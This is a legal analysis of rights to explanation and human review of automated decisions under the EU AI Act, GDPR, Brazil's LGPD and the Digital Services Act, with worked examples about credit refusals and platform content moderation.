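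Lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 of the AI Act wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Under the prevailing view of Article 22, it did not apply if a person checked the individual case, even if that person mostly deferred to the machine. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right, but they argue that Article 86 must still add something and that it covers any use of the system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result. The German version of Recital 171 is narrower and refers to decisions based "predominantly" on the output.

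Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but not to human review or to contest the decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so she would still rely on the GDPR if the refusal was solely automated.

The date from which she can use Article 86 is unclear. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 (Holistic AI, *Article 113*), and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them moved to the same date.

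Under the same regulation, if a high-risk system was in service before the new date, the Act covers its operators only if the design later changes significantly. The rules on banned practices apply regardless. Read literally, this excludes every credit-scoring system that a private bank uses today. Article 86 is therefore in force but appears to apply to almost nothing until December 2027, and a bank that keeps its old model unchanged could remain exempt after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

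### Does the right fail because people have to ask?

To get one wrong entry corrected, the credit-card applicant had to realise that software had refused her, know that she could ask why, understand the answer and then make a second request, for a person to review the decision. Many people will give up and apply to another bank. Even good reviewers only open the files of people who ask.

Defenders of the GDPR reply that its most important duties apply even if no one makes a request. The bank must notify everyone, assess the risks under Article 35 before it starts making such decisions, and be able to demonstrate throughout that it complies. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) took this position in its advice on Article 22. It wrote that automated decisions must always be recognisable, transparent and explainable to the person concerned, and that the risk assessment must cover compliance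 with Article 22 in full.

Enforcement cases support both sides. The Berlin and Hamburg fines followed requests by customers who wanted to know why they had been refused, and without those requests the authorities might never have investigated. In the second Foodinho case, one deactivated account led to an investigation of how the company treated tens of thousands of riders, most of whom had presumably never made a request. Notice is the weakest part of the reply, because a paragraph in a privacy policy informs few people, and when a company hides its automation, people don't know they have a reason to complain.

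But the bank can learn of some mistakes only from the person concerned. It could test its model for years without discovering that this applicant never owed €640 for a phone. Once she shows that the agency attached a previous tenant's debt to her file, the bank has reason to suspect similar errors in other files. Article 5(1)(d) requires the bank to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, including data about people who never asked it to.

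## Brazil's right to review without a guaranteed human reviewer

If the credit-card applicant with the previous tenant's phone bill lived in Recife, she could ask the bank for a review under Article 20 of the LGPD, but the bank could leave that review to software. Brazil's Congress twice passed a text that would have guaranteed her a human reviewer, but the LGPD no longer included that guarantee when it came into force in September 2020.

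### How the human reviewer disappeared

The original LGPD of August 2018 entitled people to a review "by a natural person". That December, outgoing President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869. A provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into an ordinary law. This one mainly set up the ANPD, but it also deleted the words "by a natural person" from Article 20.

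According to Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, when Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it added a third paragraph to Article 20 requiring a natural person to carry out the review, under rules the ANPD would set. The ANPD was to consider the organisation's nature and size, or how much data it processed, so it could have required less of a small company than of a bank. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019.

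According to the veto message, human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with how banks assess credit risk. Consumers would then get less credit on worse terms, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

The worry about cost has some basis. Article 20 applies to any decision that affects a person's interests, so a shop with ten million customers could face a great many requests about trivial matters. Almada and Maranhão point out that a procedure for human control copied from Europe would be hard to run at this larger volume. But companies would have had to review a decision only if the person asked, and most people don't ask. In the earlier example of a lender with 20,000 refusals a year, 150 people objected. If each file took an employee 40 minutes, the lender would need 100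 hours of work a year. Lenders in the EU have generally had to offer human intervention since 2018, and they still use software to decide on loans. Congress could have addressed the remaining concern by requiring human review only for serious decisions.

Congress could also have overridden the veto. Almada and Maranhão report that both houses voted in favour of restoring the paragraph, but fell short of the majority of all members that an override requires. They conclude that the legislature in the end rejected a right to human review. This is true of the outcome, but it is an odd description of a vote in which most of those voting supported human review.

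Critics of the veto argue that it also damaged the right to an explanation. If an employee has to review a refusal, someone at the bank must be able to understand it and can then explain it to the applicant. A bank that reviews refusals with software doesn't need such a person.

### What Article 20 still gives

The applicant can still demand a review, but Article 20 sets no deadline and doesn't describe what the bank has to do. She can also demand the criteria and procedures behind the decision, apart from trade secrets. If the bank relies on secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination, but she wouldn't learn from the audit whether the bank had described its criteria truthfully. In the EU, a court or the data protection authority would look at the disputed information for her.

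Almada and Maranhão ask how people can request a review when they do not know that software made the decision, and how anyone can review a result when nobody can tell which factors produced it. Part of their answer is Article 46 of the LGPD, which requires organisations to take protective measures from the design stage on. On their reading, a bank, for example, must build its system so that its decisions can be reviewed, and this duty can also protect people when a decision is only partly automated.

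Article 18 of the LGPD separately lets people have wrong data corrected, but a review can also change the decision itself. Almada and Maranhão explain the difference with the example of software that screens CVs. Correction deals with information, which is true or false. Letting a candidate through to the next round is an action, and it can be unfair or unlawful even if every fact in the file is accurate. In the phone bill case, correction would remove the debt from the applicant's file, but only a review could overturn the refusal to issue a credit card.

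### Can software carry out the review?

The argument for allowing software to conduct the review is that Article 20 grants a right to review without specifying the reviewer, and lawmakers deliberately removed the words "by a natural person". A court that required a human reviewer would restore through interpretation a right that the veto had removed.

But this argument shows only that the reviewer may be a machine, which must still actually review the decision. In the earlier example, the applicant needed 600 points for the card but had 560, after losing 70 for the unpaid bill. If the bank runs the same program on the same data, it will get 560 again and will have reviewed nothing. If it first deletes the bill, she will get 630 points and the card, but only because the bank corrected the data, which Article 18 already allows her to demand.

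A second run doesn't help if the fault is in the program. Almada and Maranhão distinguish between errors caused by bad data and errors in how the developers modelled the problem or how the software runs. Even a perfect database can't prevent the second kind. If the model marks down everyone who lives at an address where somebody once defaulted, it will do so on every run. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, begin with a Scottish football club whose automatic camera repeatedly mistook the referee's bald head for the ball, an error that rerunning the same software would not have fixed.

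A more demanding reading follows from Almada and Maranhão's view that a review should cover the whole process that led to the decision and make sure that each step was adequate, even if the reviewer then reaches the same result. Running the same program again would not satisfy this reading. A different program might, if it could take in the applicant's objection, examine the steps and change the outcome. In 2019 few people could have named such a program. Today's language models can read a tenancy agreement and identify that the tenant moved in after the bill was due, so the argument that only a human can consider new reasons is now weaker. However, the bank would still choose and configure both programs, and if it built them from the same past lending decisions, they would probably share some faults.

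Lawyers who think the law requires a human reviewer despite the veto rely on the LGPD's general principles, which include transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. They also rely on Brazil's constitution, which protects human dignity, due process and the right to a defence, and since 2022 has protected personal data as a fundamental right. Some of these guarantees bind private organisations too. In 2005 the Supreme Federal Court held that a composers' association could not expel a member without letting him defend himself. A driver who loses his income when an app cuts him off is in a similar position.

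The 2005 case is a good argument for a right to a hearing, but less obviously for a right to a human reviewer. Due process requires that somebody consider the defence before the decision becomes final. The drafters of that guarantee certainly had people in mind, but nobody had to decide whether a machine could do it. Anyone who uses the case to argue for human review also has to explain why the constitution requires it for every automated decision when the LGPD deliberately left it out.

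Wimmer and Doneda argue that human involvement can be an ethical requirement whether or not it reduces errors. This is most plausible when right and wrong are matters of judgement, or when a decision depends on perceptions and values that a machine can't grasp. The need grows with the risk to fundamental rights, the danger of discrimination and the difficulty of undoing the effects. It shrinks if the system is transparent and open to audit, the person can understand the decision, little is at stake, or users help to configure the system.

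This graded approach is more convincing than requiring human review of every request or of none. Software review is enough for a customer who disputes a two-real discount, but a driver accused of assaulting a passenger needs a person to weigh two conflicting accounts. The approach would be hard to apply, though, because a company would have to know in advance which requests need a human reviewer, and Article 20 provides no guidance on this.

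### From credit scores to deactivated drivers

Before the LGPD, a 2011 law on credit registers let people ask a lender to review a decision made exclusively by automated means. Like the LGPD, it did not mention a human reviewer. In November 2014, still before the LGPD, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, decided a test case on credit scoring, and lower courts had to follow its ruling.

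The STJ held that companies may score consumers without their consent. Consumers can ask which personal data went into the score and where the data came from, but the formula remains a trade secret. A company owes damages if it uses excessive or sensitive information, or if someone is wrongly refused credit because of incorrect or outdated data. These rights would have helped the applicant with the phone bill, since she could have found the debt among the data and claimed compensation if it was the reason she was refused the card. They would have helped her much less if the data had been correct but the formula unreasonable.

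The LGPD may apply more broadly. Almada and Maranhão argue that Article 20 covers decisions that create a profile as well as decisions that use one. Under their reading, if a bank employee refuses a loan because of a score, the applicant could ask for a review of the score itself, even though a human made the lending decision.

In June 2024 the STJ applied Article 20 to a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed. According to *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026), the court held that the information the platform used to exclude him was personal data, and that a decision affecting his professional profile had to respect transparency and the right to review. The platform may suspend a driver without warning if there is a risk to it or its users, but afterwards it must tell him the reasons, let him defend himself, and make a review possible. If he asks,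 it must also give him clear information about the criteria and procedures it used.

It makes sense to suspend the driver before hearing his side, because a platform can't leave a possibly dangerous driver on the road while it waits. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach when it let X restrict Danny Mekić's account during an investigation but not leave him uninformed. The STJ guarantees a fair hearing but, according to Silva and colleagues, leaves open whether a human must conduct it.

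Silva and colleagues also studied how often people use Article 20. They belong to a joint project of the research centre Cedis/IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil. From 24,634 documents published between October 2024 and October 2025, they selected 5,555 judgments that discussed the LGPD in some depth and cited at least one of its articles. An AI tool sorted the documents and was about 94% accurate on a random sample of 300.

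The right to review came up in 230 of the 5,555 judgments, or about 4%. Courts cited it more often than any other data subject's right, followed by correction with 144 and access with 121. About two thirds of the cases were in the ordinary state courts and one third in the labour courts. None of the judgments on data subjects' rights came from a higher court, so the STJ added nothing to its 2024 ruling in that period.

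In practice, Article 20 matters most to people who have lost an account. Many of the cases concern drivers and couriers whose apps blocked them, or users shut out of social networks and online marketplaces. Courts in these cases often rely on Article 20 to demand reasons, transparency and a human review. In the 94 judgments on credit, they tend to mention the article but decide on other grounds, usually the rights to access, correct or delete data. This may be because a blocked driver wants a different decision, whereas many credit claimants objected to a negative entry or to companies selling their data.

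Some judges treat an automated block as unlawful if the driver had no chance of defence or human review. They award damages and order the platform to restore the account at once, in effect applying the human review requirement that Bolsonaro vetoed. Others reject the claim because the driver can't prove that he formally asked the platform for a review before he sued. The wording of Article 20 supports the second group, since the right depends on a request, but a driver who doesn't know why the app locked him out may not know what to ask for. Sending the request in writing and keeping a copy would help a driver prove that he made it.

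Two rulings from 2025 show how Article 20 can help people challenge automated decisions when judges apply it rigorously. In Minas Gerais, a car rental agency refused to honour a woman's confirmed online booking because of an "internal data analysis", then told her that the LGPD prevented it from explaining what that meant. In September, the judge held that the LGPD required the company to explain, that companies can't use the law to avoid questions, and that the woman was entitled to damages. In August, a regional labour court had ruled for a driver whose account an app had deactivated without a hearing or adequate reasons. The court used Article 20 to support its finding that the dismissal was unlawful, and it also recognised him as an employee. The LGPD has a smaller role in most labour cases because Article 20 doesn't determine whether someone is an employee.

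### The ANPD has yet to regulate Article 20

The ANPD could settle many of these disputes, but it has not yet issued a binding rule on how organisations must carry out a review. Article 20 has been binding since 2020, and without such a rule, companies and judges have had to work out for themselves what it requires.

The ANPD's 2024 consultation, which it summarised in Technical Note 12/2025, did not settle when the law requires human review. Furtado reports that contributors shared a concern about decisions on credit, employment and digital profiles, but called for meaningful human review only "when required". The ANPD still lists the question of when it is required among the problems that a future rule has to solve.

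Meanwhile the agency has drafted a regulation on data subjects' rights in general. A legal opinion from the federal attorney general's office, AGU (2025), describes the draft as it stood in September 2025, before the public consultation. It would fill several of the gaps in Article 20:

| Question | LGPD Article 20 | The ANPD's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which solely automated decisions? | Those that affect the person's interests | Those that significantly affect the person's interests or rights |
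| How long may a review take? | No deadline | The organisation must answer within 30 days |
| How long may an explanation take? | No deadline | 15 days |
| What must the organisation explain? | Criteria and procedures | How the system works, the data and criteria used, the risks and the steps of the decision |
| Can the person correct data before the review? | Not mentioned | Yes, within five days |
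| Can a review make things worse? | Not mentioned | No |

Being able to correct data first would help the applicant with the phone bill. The bank would have to offer her an explanation and then give her five days to point out errors before it reviewed the refusal. She would no longer have to guess the bank's reasons when contesting its decision.

The draft also covers token human involvement, such as a clerk who only clicks "confirm". An organisation could refuse a review because a human took part in the decision, but only if it proved that the involvement was substantial. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also placed the burden of proof on the organisation in Uber's case. Under the draft, a company could not reject a request by citing trade secrets in general terms and would have to justify the refusal in writing.

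The AGU found no illegality in the substance of the draft, but it criticised some of the wording. The draft refers to a "proven" trade secret but sets out no procedure for proving one. It also prohibits leaving people in a "worse situation" but gives no criteria for deciding what counts as worse. A customer who asks for a higher credit limit and has it lowered is clearly worse off, but it is less clear whether a customer is worse off if the bank raises both the limit and the interest rate.

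The draft would reduce people's rights by adding the word "significantly", which would exclude minor decisions that the LGPD now covers. The practical argument for this change is that fewer trivial requests would leave more time for serious ones. But a regulation ranks below a statute, and a court could well hold that the ANPD may not add a limit to this right that Congress did not include.

The AGU's summary of the draft mentions no duty to use a human reviewer. During the internal consultation, a commenter pointed out that the agency's board had decided against requiring human customer service in its rules on data protection officers. That decision concerned a different subject, but it suggests the board may have little enthusiasm for requiring human reviewers by regulation.

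The ANPD's draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* schedules final approval of the general rules on data subjects' rights for the first half of 2027. It lists the review of automated decisions as a separate project, which includes criteria for a possible requirement of human intervention. That project would begin with an impact study in the first half of 2028, followed by a consultation in the second half. The agenda sets no date for its approval, so on this schedule a binding decision on whether the reviewer must be human would not come before 2029.

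The delay is partly due to limited resources. In February 2026 a new law made the ANPD a full regulatory agency with more autonomy, but the agency also has to enforce a new law on children's safety online and new duties for internet platforms. Nine of the 17 projects in the draft agenda concern these tasks. In a note on the agenda, ANPD (2026) reports that of the 19 projects planned for 2025 and 2026, it had completed one, was working on 17 and had not started one, on the use of personal data to protect credit. Lenders rely on credit protection as the legal basis for scoring.

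Enforcement has been modest as well. The ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. A newsletter by the law firm TozziniFreire counted eight completed sanction cases and four under way around the end of 2025. Silva and colleagues describe the first case, against Telekall, which offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election campaigning. No sanction so far appears to rest on Article 20.

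The ANPD's *Voto de Diretor(a) Relator(a)*, an opinion by one of its directors, quotes the rule that the agency analyses complaints in aggregate and responds to them in a standardised way. A complaint is therefore unlikely to get an individual refusal reversed. The method is reasonable for finding companies that ignore thousands of requests, but the applicant with the phone bill wants her own case reconsidered. If the bank refuses, she has to go to court.

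### The AI bill would bring the human back for some decisions

Congress may restore human review through Bill 2338/2023, which would create a general law on artificial intelligence. As introduced, the bill would have let people request human intervention or review when an AI system's decision, prediction or recommendation had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. If human review was demonstrably impossible, the operator would have had to provide an effective alternative that took the person's arguments into account.

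The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. It gives people affected by high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. This is close to the graded approach of Wimmer and Doneda, and it addresses the veto's main objection, because a shop wouldn't need staff to reconsider every personalised discount. The right to contest also covers recommendations and predictions, so a company would find it harder to avoid a challenge by having an employee approve what the system proposes.

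However, the Senate qualified the right to human review, which applies "taking into account" the context, the risk and the state of the art in technology. The reference to the state of the art is ambiguous. It could mean that companies must use the best available tools to help reviewers understand a system. But a company could also argue, more easily every year, that software has become so good that a human reviewer adds nothing.

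The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee for it in 2025. If the deputies change the text, it returns to the Senate. The ANPD's 2026 note on its agenda still refers to the AI law as a future one.

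## From a platform's statement of reasons to a human-supervised complaint

Article 20(6) of the DSA gives people who complain to an online platform some of the human involvement that President Bolsonaro vetoed in Brazil.

Suppose a woman in Lyon who makes kitchen knives posts a photo of one on a large social network. Detection software classifies the photo as an advert for a weapon, and the platform removes it within seconds. A man in Košice reports a post that calls for attacks on his Roma neighbours, and the platform leaves it up. Each can challenge the platform's decision.

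| Step | Who can use it | Time limit | Must a human take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of illegal content (Article 16) | Anyone | The provider must decide in a "timely" manner | No, but the provider must tell the notifier if it used automation |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The user whose content or account the provider restricts | At the latest when the restriction begins | No |
| Complaint to the platform (Article 20) | That user, and anyone whose notice the platform rejected | At least six months to complain; no fixed deadline for the answer | Yes |
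| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | The same people, whether or not they complained to the platform first | None in the DSA for applying; the body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | Article 21 has no rule on this, but the body must be independent and have the necessary expertise |
| Court | Anyone with a claim under national law | National limitation periods | Yes, a judge |

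Platforms normally have to run a complaint system and take part in out-of-court disputes only if their operators have at least 50 employees or about €10 million in annual turnover.

### What the platform has to tell her

Article 17(3) sets out the minimum contents of a statement of reasons. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, separates the information that every user must get from the information that depends on the case. The knife-maker must always learn:

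- what kind of restriction the platform imposed
- the facts it relied on, such as whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative
- the law or the contract term that it applied, and why her photo breaches it
- how she can challenge the decision

Where relevant, the platform must add how long the restriction lasts, which countries it covers and what part automation played. It may name the person who reported her only if this is strictly necessary. Someone accused of infringing a trademark needs to know who claims to own it, but someone accused of posting images of child abuse can usually defend themselves without knowing who complained.

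A platform must disclose whether it used automation to detect a post and whether it used automation to decide what to do about it. Software may flag a post for an employee to judge, or remove one that a neighbour reported. In the knife-maker's case, software did both the detecting and the deciding. In a good statement, the platform would identify the photo, cite the rule against selling weapons, and explain that software took the knife for a weapon and no employee looked at the photo. She would then know to reply that it is a kitchen knife. If she learns only that she broke the "community standards", she has to guess what to contest.

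Husovec expects the biggest platforms to automate the writing of these statements. He also points out an exception when a public authority orders the removal under Article 9 of the DSA. The platform then passes on the authority's reasons, and the user normally has to challenge the order instead of complaining to the platform.

In practice, the reasons are often too vague to be useful. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often tells users only that they broke "a" rule. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost his Facebook account and with it the linked Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental business. By his account, Meta's email gave no concrete reason. When he clicked the appeal link, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. Meta said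 that it provides reasons as the DSA requires.

### The complaint to the platform

Complaining is free, and the platform must accept complaints electronically. The knife-maker can argue that her photo breaks no rule or that removing it was too harsh. If she is right, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Husovec infers that the platform must keep removed content for the whole complaint period, because otherwise it could not restore the content.

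The man in Košice has a weaker right to reasons. The platform must tell him what it decided about his notice and how he can challenge the decision, but Article 16(5) doesn't expressly require it to explain why. Husovec argues that platforms should give notifiers an explanation equivalent to a statement of reasons, since people can hardly contest a refusal they don't understand. The argument is sensible, and the CJEU used a similar one when it derived a right to an explanation from the GDPR. But the next article of the DSA spells out a duty to give reasons, so a court might conclude that the drafters left it out of Article 16 on purpose.

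The DSA sets no deadline for the platform's answer. A week's delay may not matter for a holiday photo, but it could cost the knife-maker most of her Christmas sales.

### How little human work is enough?

Article 20(6), as reprinted by Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely" by automated means. It doesn't specify how long an employee must spend on a complaint or whether the employee must read it.

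The word "supervision" could describe distant oversight. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints a day, lets software decide all of them, and has employees recheck a random 1,000 the next morning. The employees are supervising the system, but software alone has decided the other 99,000 complaints, which the second half of the sentence prohibits. Recital 58 refers to human review where a platform uses automated means, which also suggests that sampling is not enough.

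The platform might instead have employees confirm the software's proposed answers, one every six seconds. A human would then formally take part in each decision, but "solely" also appears in Article 22 of the GDPR, where data protection authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement. Courts would have good reason to apply the same standard here, especially as Article 20(4) of the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints diligently. Husovec considers a proper response to the complainant's objections the minimum, and an employee can't check for that in six seconds.

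Some efficient procedures should still be lawful. If a faulty filter removes 5,000 photos of kitchen knives, an employee who examines the fault and restores them all has made a real decision about each photo, even though this took less than a second per complaint. Rejecting 5,000 complaints together would be much riskier, because one photo may show an illegal weapon while another doesn't.

It is unclear how Meta handles complaints. It announced in March 2026 that AI systems would take over more moderation decisions and that people would play a central role in the most critical ones, such as appeals against account deactivations. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether a human is guaranteed to oversee an appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also assesses the appeal. Meta did not answer. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported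 in July that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often more AI. If Meta's software rejects complaints without human involvement, Meta is breaking Article 20(6), but users can't see whether anyone was involved.

Article 12 of the DSA, as reprinted by Hannes Snellman, also lets users reach a person by requiring providers to offer a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. But the employee who answers needn't have any power over moderation. Ann Austin, founder of the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for Meta's verified subscriptions because they promise access to human support. She reached an employee once, who couldn't help her, and Meta later disabled the account permanently.

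### A second opinion from outside

The knife-maker can also take her dispute to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. She can choose any body that covers her kind of dispute, including one in another member state. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

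Husovec and Fiala proposed this kind of incentive and tested it experimentally before the DSA adopted it. Platforms tend to remove too much because a wrongful removal costs them almost nothing. If users can take mistakes to an outsider at the platform's expense, each mistake costs the platform a little, and many disputes make it worthwhile for the platform to improve its decisions.

The weakness is that the decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much depends on the platform's cooperation. The centre is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services, and is free for users. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and issued almost 10,300 decisions.

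In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. The centre then decided in the user's favour by default, without anyone there examining the case. The problem was worst for closed accounts. More than 5,000 eligible requests concerned account suspensions, but by the end of March the centre had been able to review the content in fewer than 150 of them. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

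A default decision does little for someone whose account stays closed, and the centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms follow its decisions. A dispute can help when the platform cooperates. In December 2025 a Czech photographer submitted a dispute over an artistic nude that Facebook had removed, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. The centre took 65 days on average to decide.

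The knife-maker can also sue at any stage, as Danny Mekić did against X. The DSA lets users claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, but whether a court can order the platform to restore her photo depends mainly on national law and her contract.

### The database of statements of reasons

Online platforms must send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which has run since September 2023. In early September 2026 the database showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

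These totals provide little information about social media. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, which breaks the database down by platform and month, shows that a few marketplaces dominate it. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings from its results in some months. If Google changed how it classified these decisions, the overall share of automated decisions could move by several percentage points without any change in how platforms treat people's posts.

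Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted for the second half of 2025. They compared them with the summary reports that the platforms must publish for the same period. The table shows five of the platforms. Its middle columns give two counts of the actions that each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, and these counts should match.

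| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report | Automation according to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | No decision fully automated |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | No decision fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 99% partially automated, after detection without automation |
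| X | None | 20.9 million | Almost all without automation |

X's statements are too unreliable to show that it employs people to moderate content while TikTok leaves the work to machines. X submitted only about 220,000 statements, all of them about illegal content. In almost all of them, X described the content as synthetic media and reported making the decision without automation on the day the user posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The statements reached the database after a median delay of 31 days. X gave much more complete and consistent information in its summary report, so different teams may be responsible for the report and the statements.

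Meta's two platforms reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported far more full automation in its summary than in the database. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions against users' content in its summary, but the database contains about 170,000 comparable statements.

This is partly because platforms fill in the fields themselves and interpret them differently. If an employee approves a rule and software applies it to a million posts, one company may call the decisions fully automated and another partially automated. X argued in Mekić's case that there was no automated decision because people had chosen the software's settings. Platforms may also have a legal reason to avoid the label "fully automated", since it could help a user show that Article 22 of the GDPR applies. There is no proof that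 this incentive influenced any platform's answers, but it is a good reason not to treat those answers as neutral evidence.

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied the database soon after it opened and already found that the automation Meta and X reported in their summaries did not match what they reported in their statements. Since July 2025 platforms have had to use common templates for the summaries. Trujillo and colleagues found that the templates made the format more uniform but did not settle what "solely", "partially" and "not automated" mean. They recommend that the Commission define the terms.

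An incorrect entry could matter more to the knife-maker than to researchers. If her statement of reasons also describes a fully automated removal as partly human, she may assume somebody has already looked at her photo and decide that complaining is pointless.

### What reversal rates can and cannot show

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases.

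The later figures from Appeals Centre Europe are similar. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, including 52% of those about removed posts and 63% of those about posts left up. People like the man in Košice did particularly well, since the centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of disputes over posts reported as hate speech. Account holders won only about a third of the few suspension cases the centre could examine.

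The Commission presents the almost 50 million reversals as a success, and they certainly helped many people. But they don't show that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong, because the people who complain are not a random sample of those affected. A user who posted an obvious scam probably won't complain, while the knife-maker has a good argument and a financial reason to make it.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 300 of the wrongly affected users and 700 of the others complain, and the platform judges every complaint correctly, it reverses 30% of the contested decisions although only 2% of its removals were wrong. If 10,000 removals were wrong, but the platform's reasons were so vague that the same numbers of users from each group complained, the reversal rate would still be 30%. A low rate can be just as misleading, because software that rejects every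 complaint would produce a reversal rate of zero.

Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user in 88% of its cases, including default decisions, but most of the decisions for users were defaults issued because platforms failed to send the content.

Estimating the error rate would require carefully checking a random sample of all removals, including uncontested ones. The quality figures in the platforms' summary reports come closer to such a check. Facebook reported a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the items its systems flagged as violations were actually violations. If this held for all 172 million actions that Facebook took on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, almost seven million would have been mistakes. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, but almost all posts are harmless, so software that never flagged anything would score nearly as well.

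Facebook calculated these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check them against the posts. Other platforms' figures are hard to believe. YouTube, for example, reported that its systems found 0.15% of the violations in users' content but 99.96% of those in adverts, which suggests that it measured the two differently.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission supervises the largest platforms and opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain their appeals or provide evidence (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026).

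This is a serious defect even if a qualified employee reviews every complaint. The knife-maker could not have told the employee that her knife was for the kitchen. The employee would have seen the same photo as the software, probably along with the software's conclusion, and might well have made the same mistake.

Before the Commission reached a final decision, Meta promised to add a text box to the complaint form and let users attach up to three files. It also promised to reduce the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two, and to stop urging people to consult a lawyer first. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made these commitments legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). If Meta breaks the commitments, the Commission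 can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The commitments give users a chance to be heard but don't specify who will read what they write in the text box. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting unlawful bans. Her organisation documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. These reports can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people contact the organisation when something has gone wrong, but they show that many users found the DSA's remedies of little help.

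The Commission told the journalist that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant with the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but currently has none against Meta over content moderation or complaint routes. The 2024 proceedings continue on other matters, including scam adverts, the subject of the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which followed on 3 December.

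### Should users have to ask for a human?

As with the GDPR, critics object that people have to ask for a human, and most users never complain. The database received 23 times as many statements in six months as users filed complaints in two years, although many of those statements concerned product listings whose sellers may not have cared. People who are busy, don't write well or are afraid of drawing attention to themselves are probably the least likely to complain, even when the platform is wrong.

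Defenders of the DSA reply that nobody could review every decision at this volume. Suppose an employee needs three minutes per case and works 800 hours in half a year. Reviewing the 3.80 billion decisions in the database would take about 238,000 full-time employees. Reviewing the 794 million actions that the eight social media platforms took on their own initiative would take about 50,000. By contrast, about 2,600 employees could have handled all 165 million complaints over two years.

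The reply is therefore convincing for marketplaces. For social media, 50,000 reviewers across some of the world's richest companies would be very expensive but not impossible. The stronger objection is that reviewers would waste most of their time on obvious spam and fake accounts, and would probably soon start approving everything the software flagged for removal. Delaying every removal until someone could review it would also leave scams and threats online for longer.

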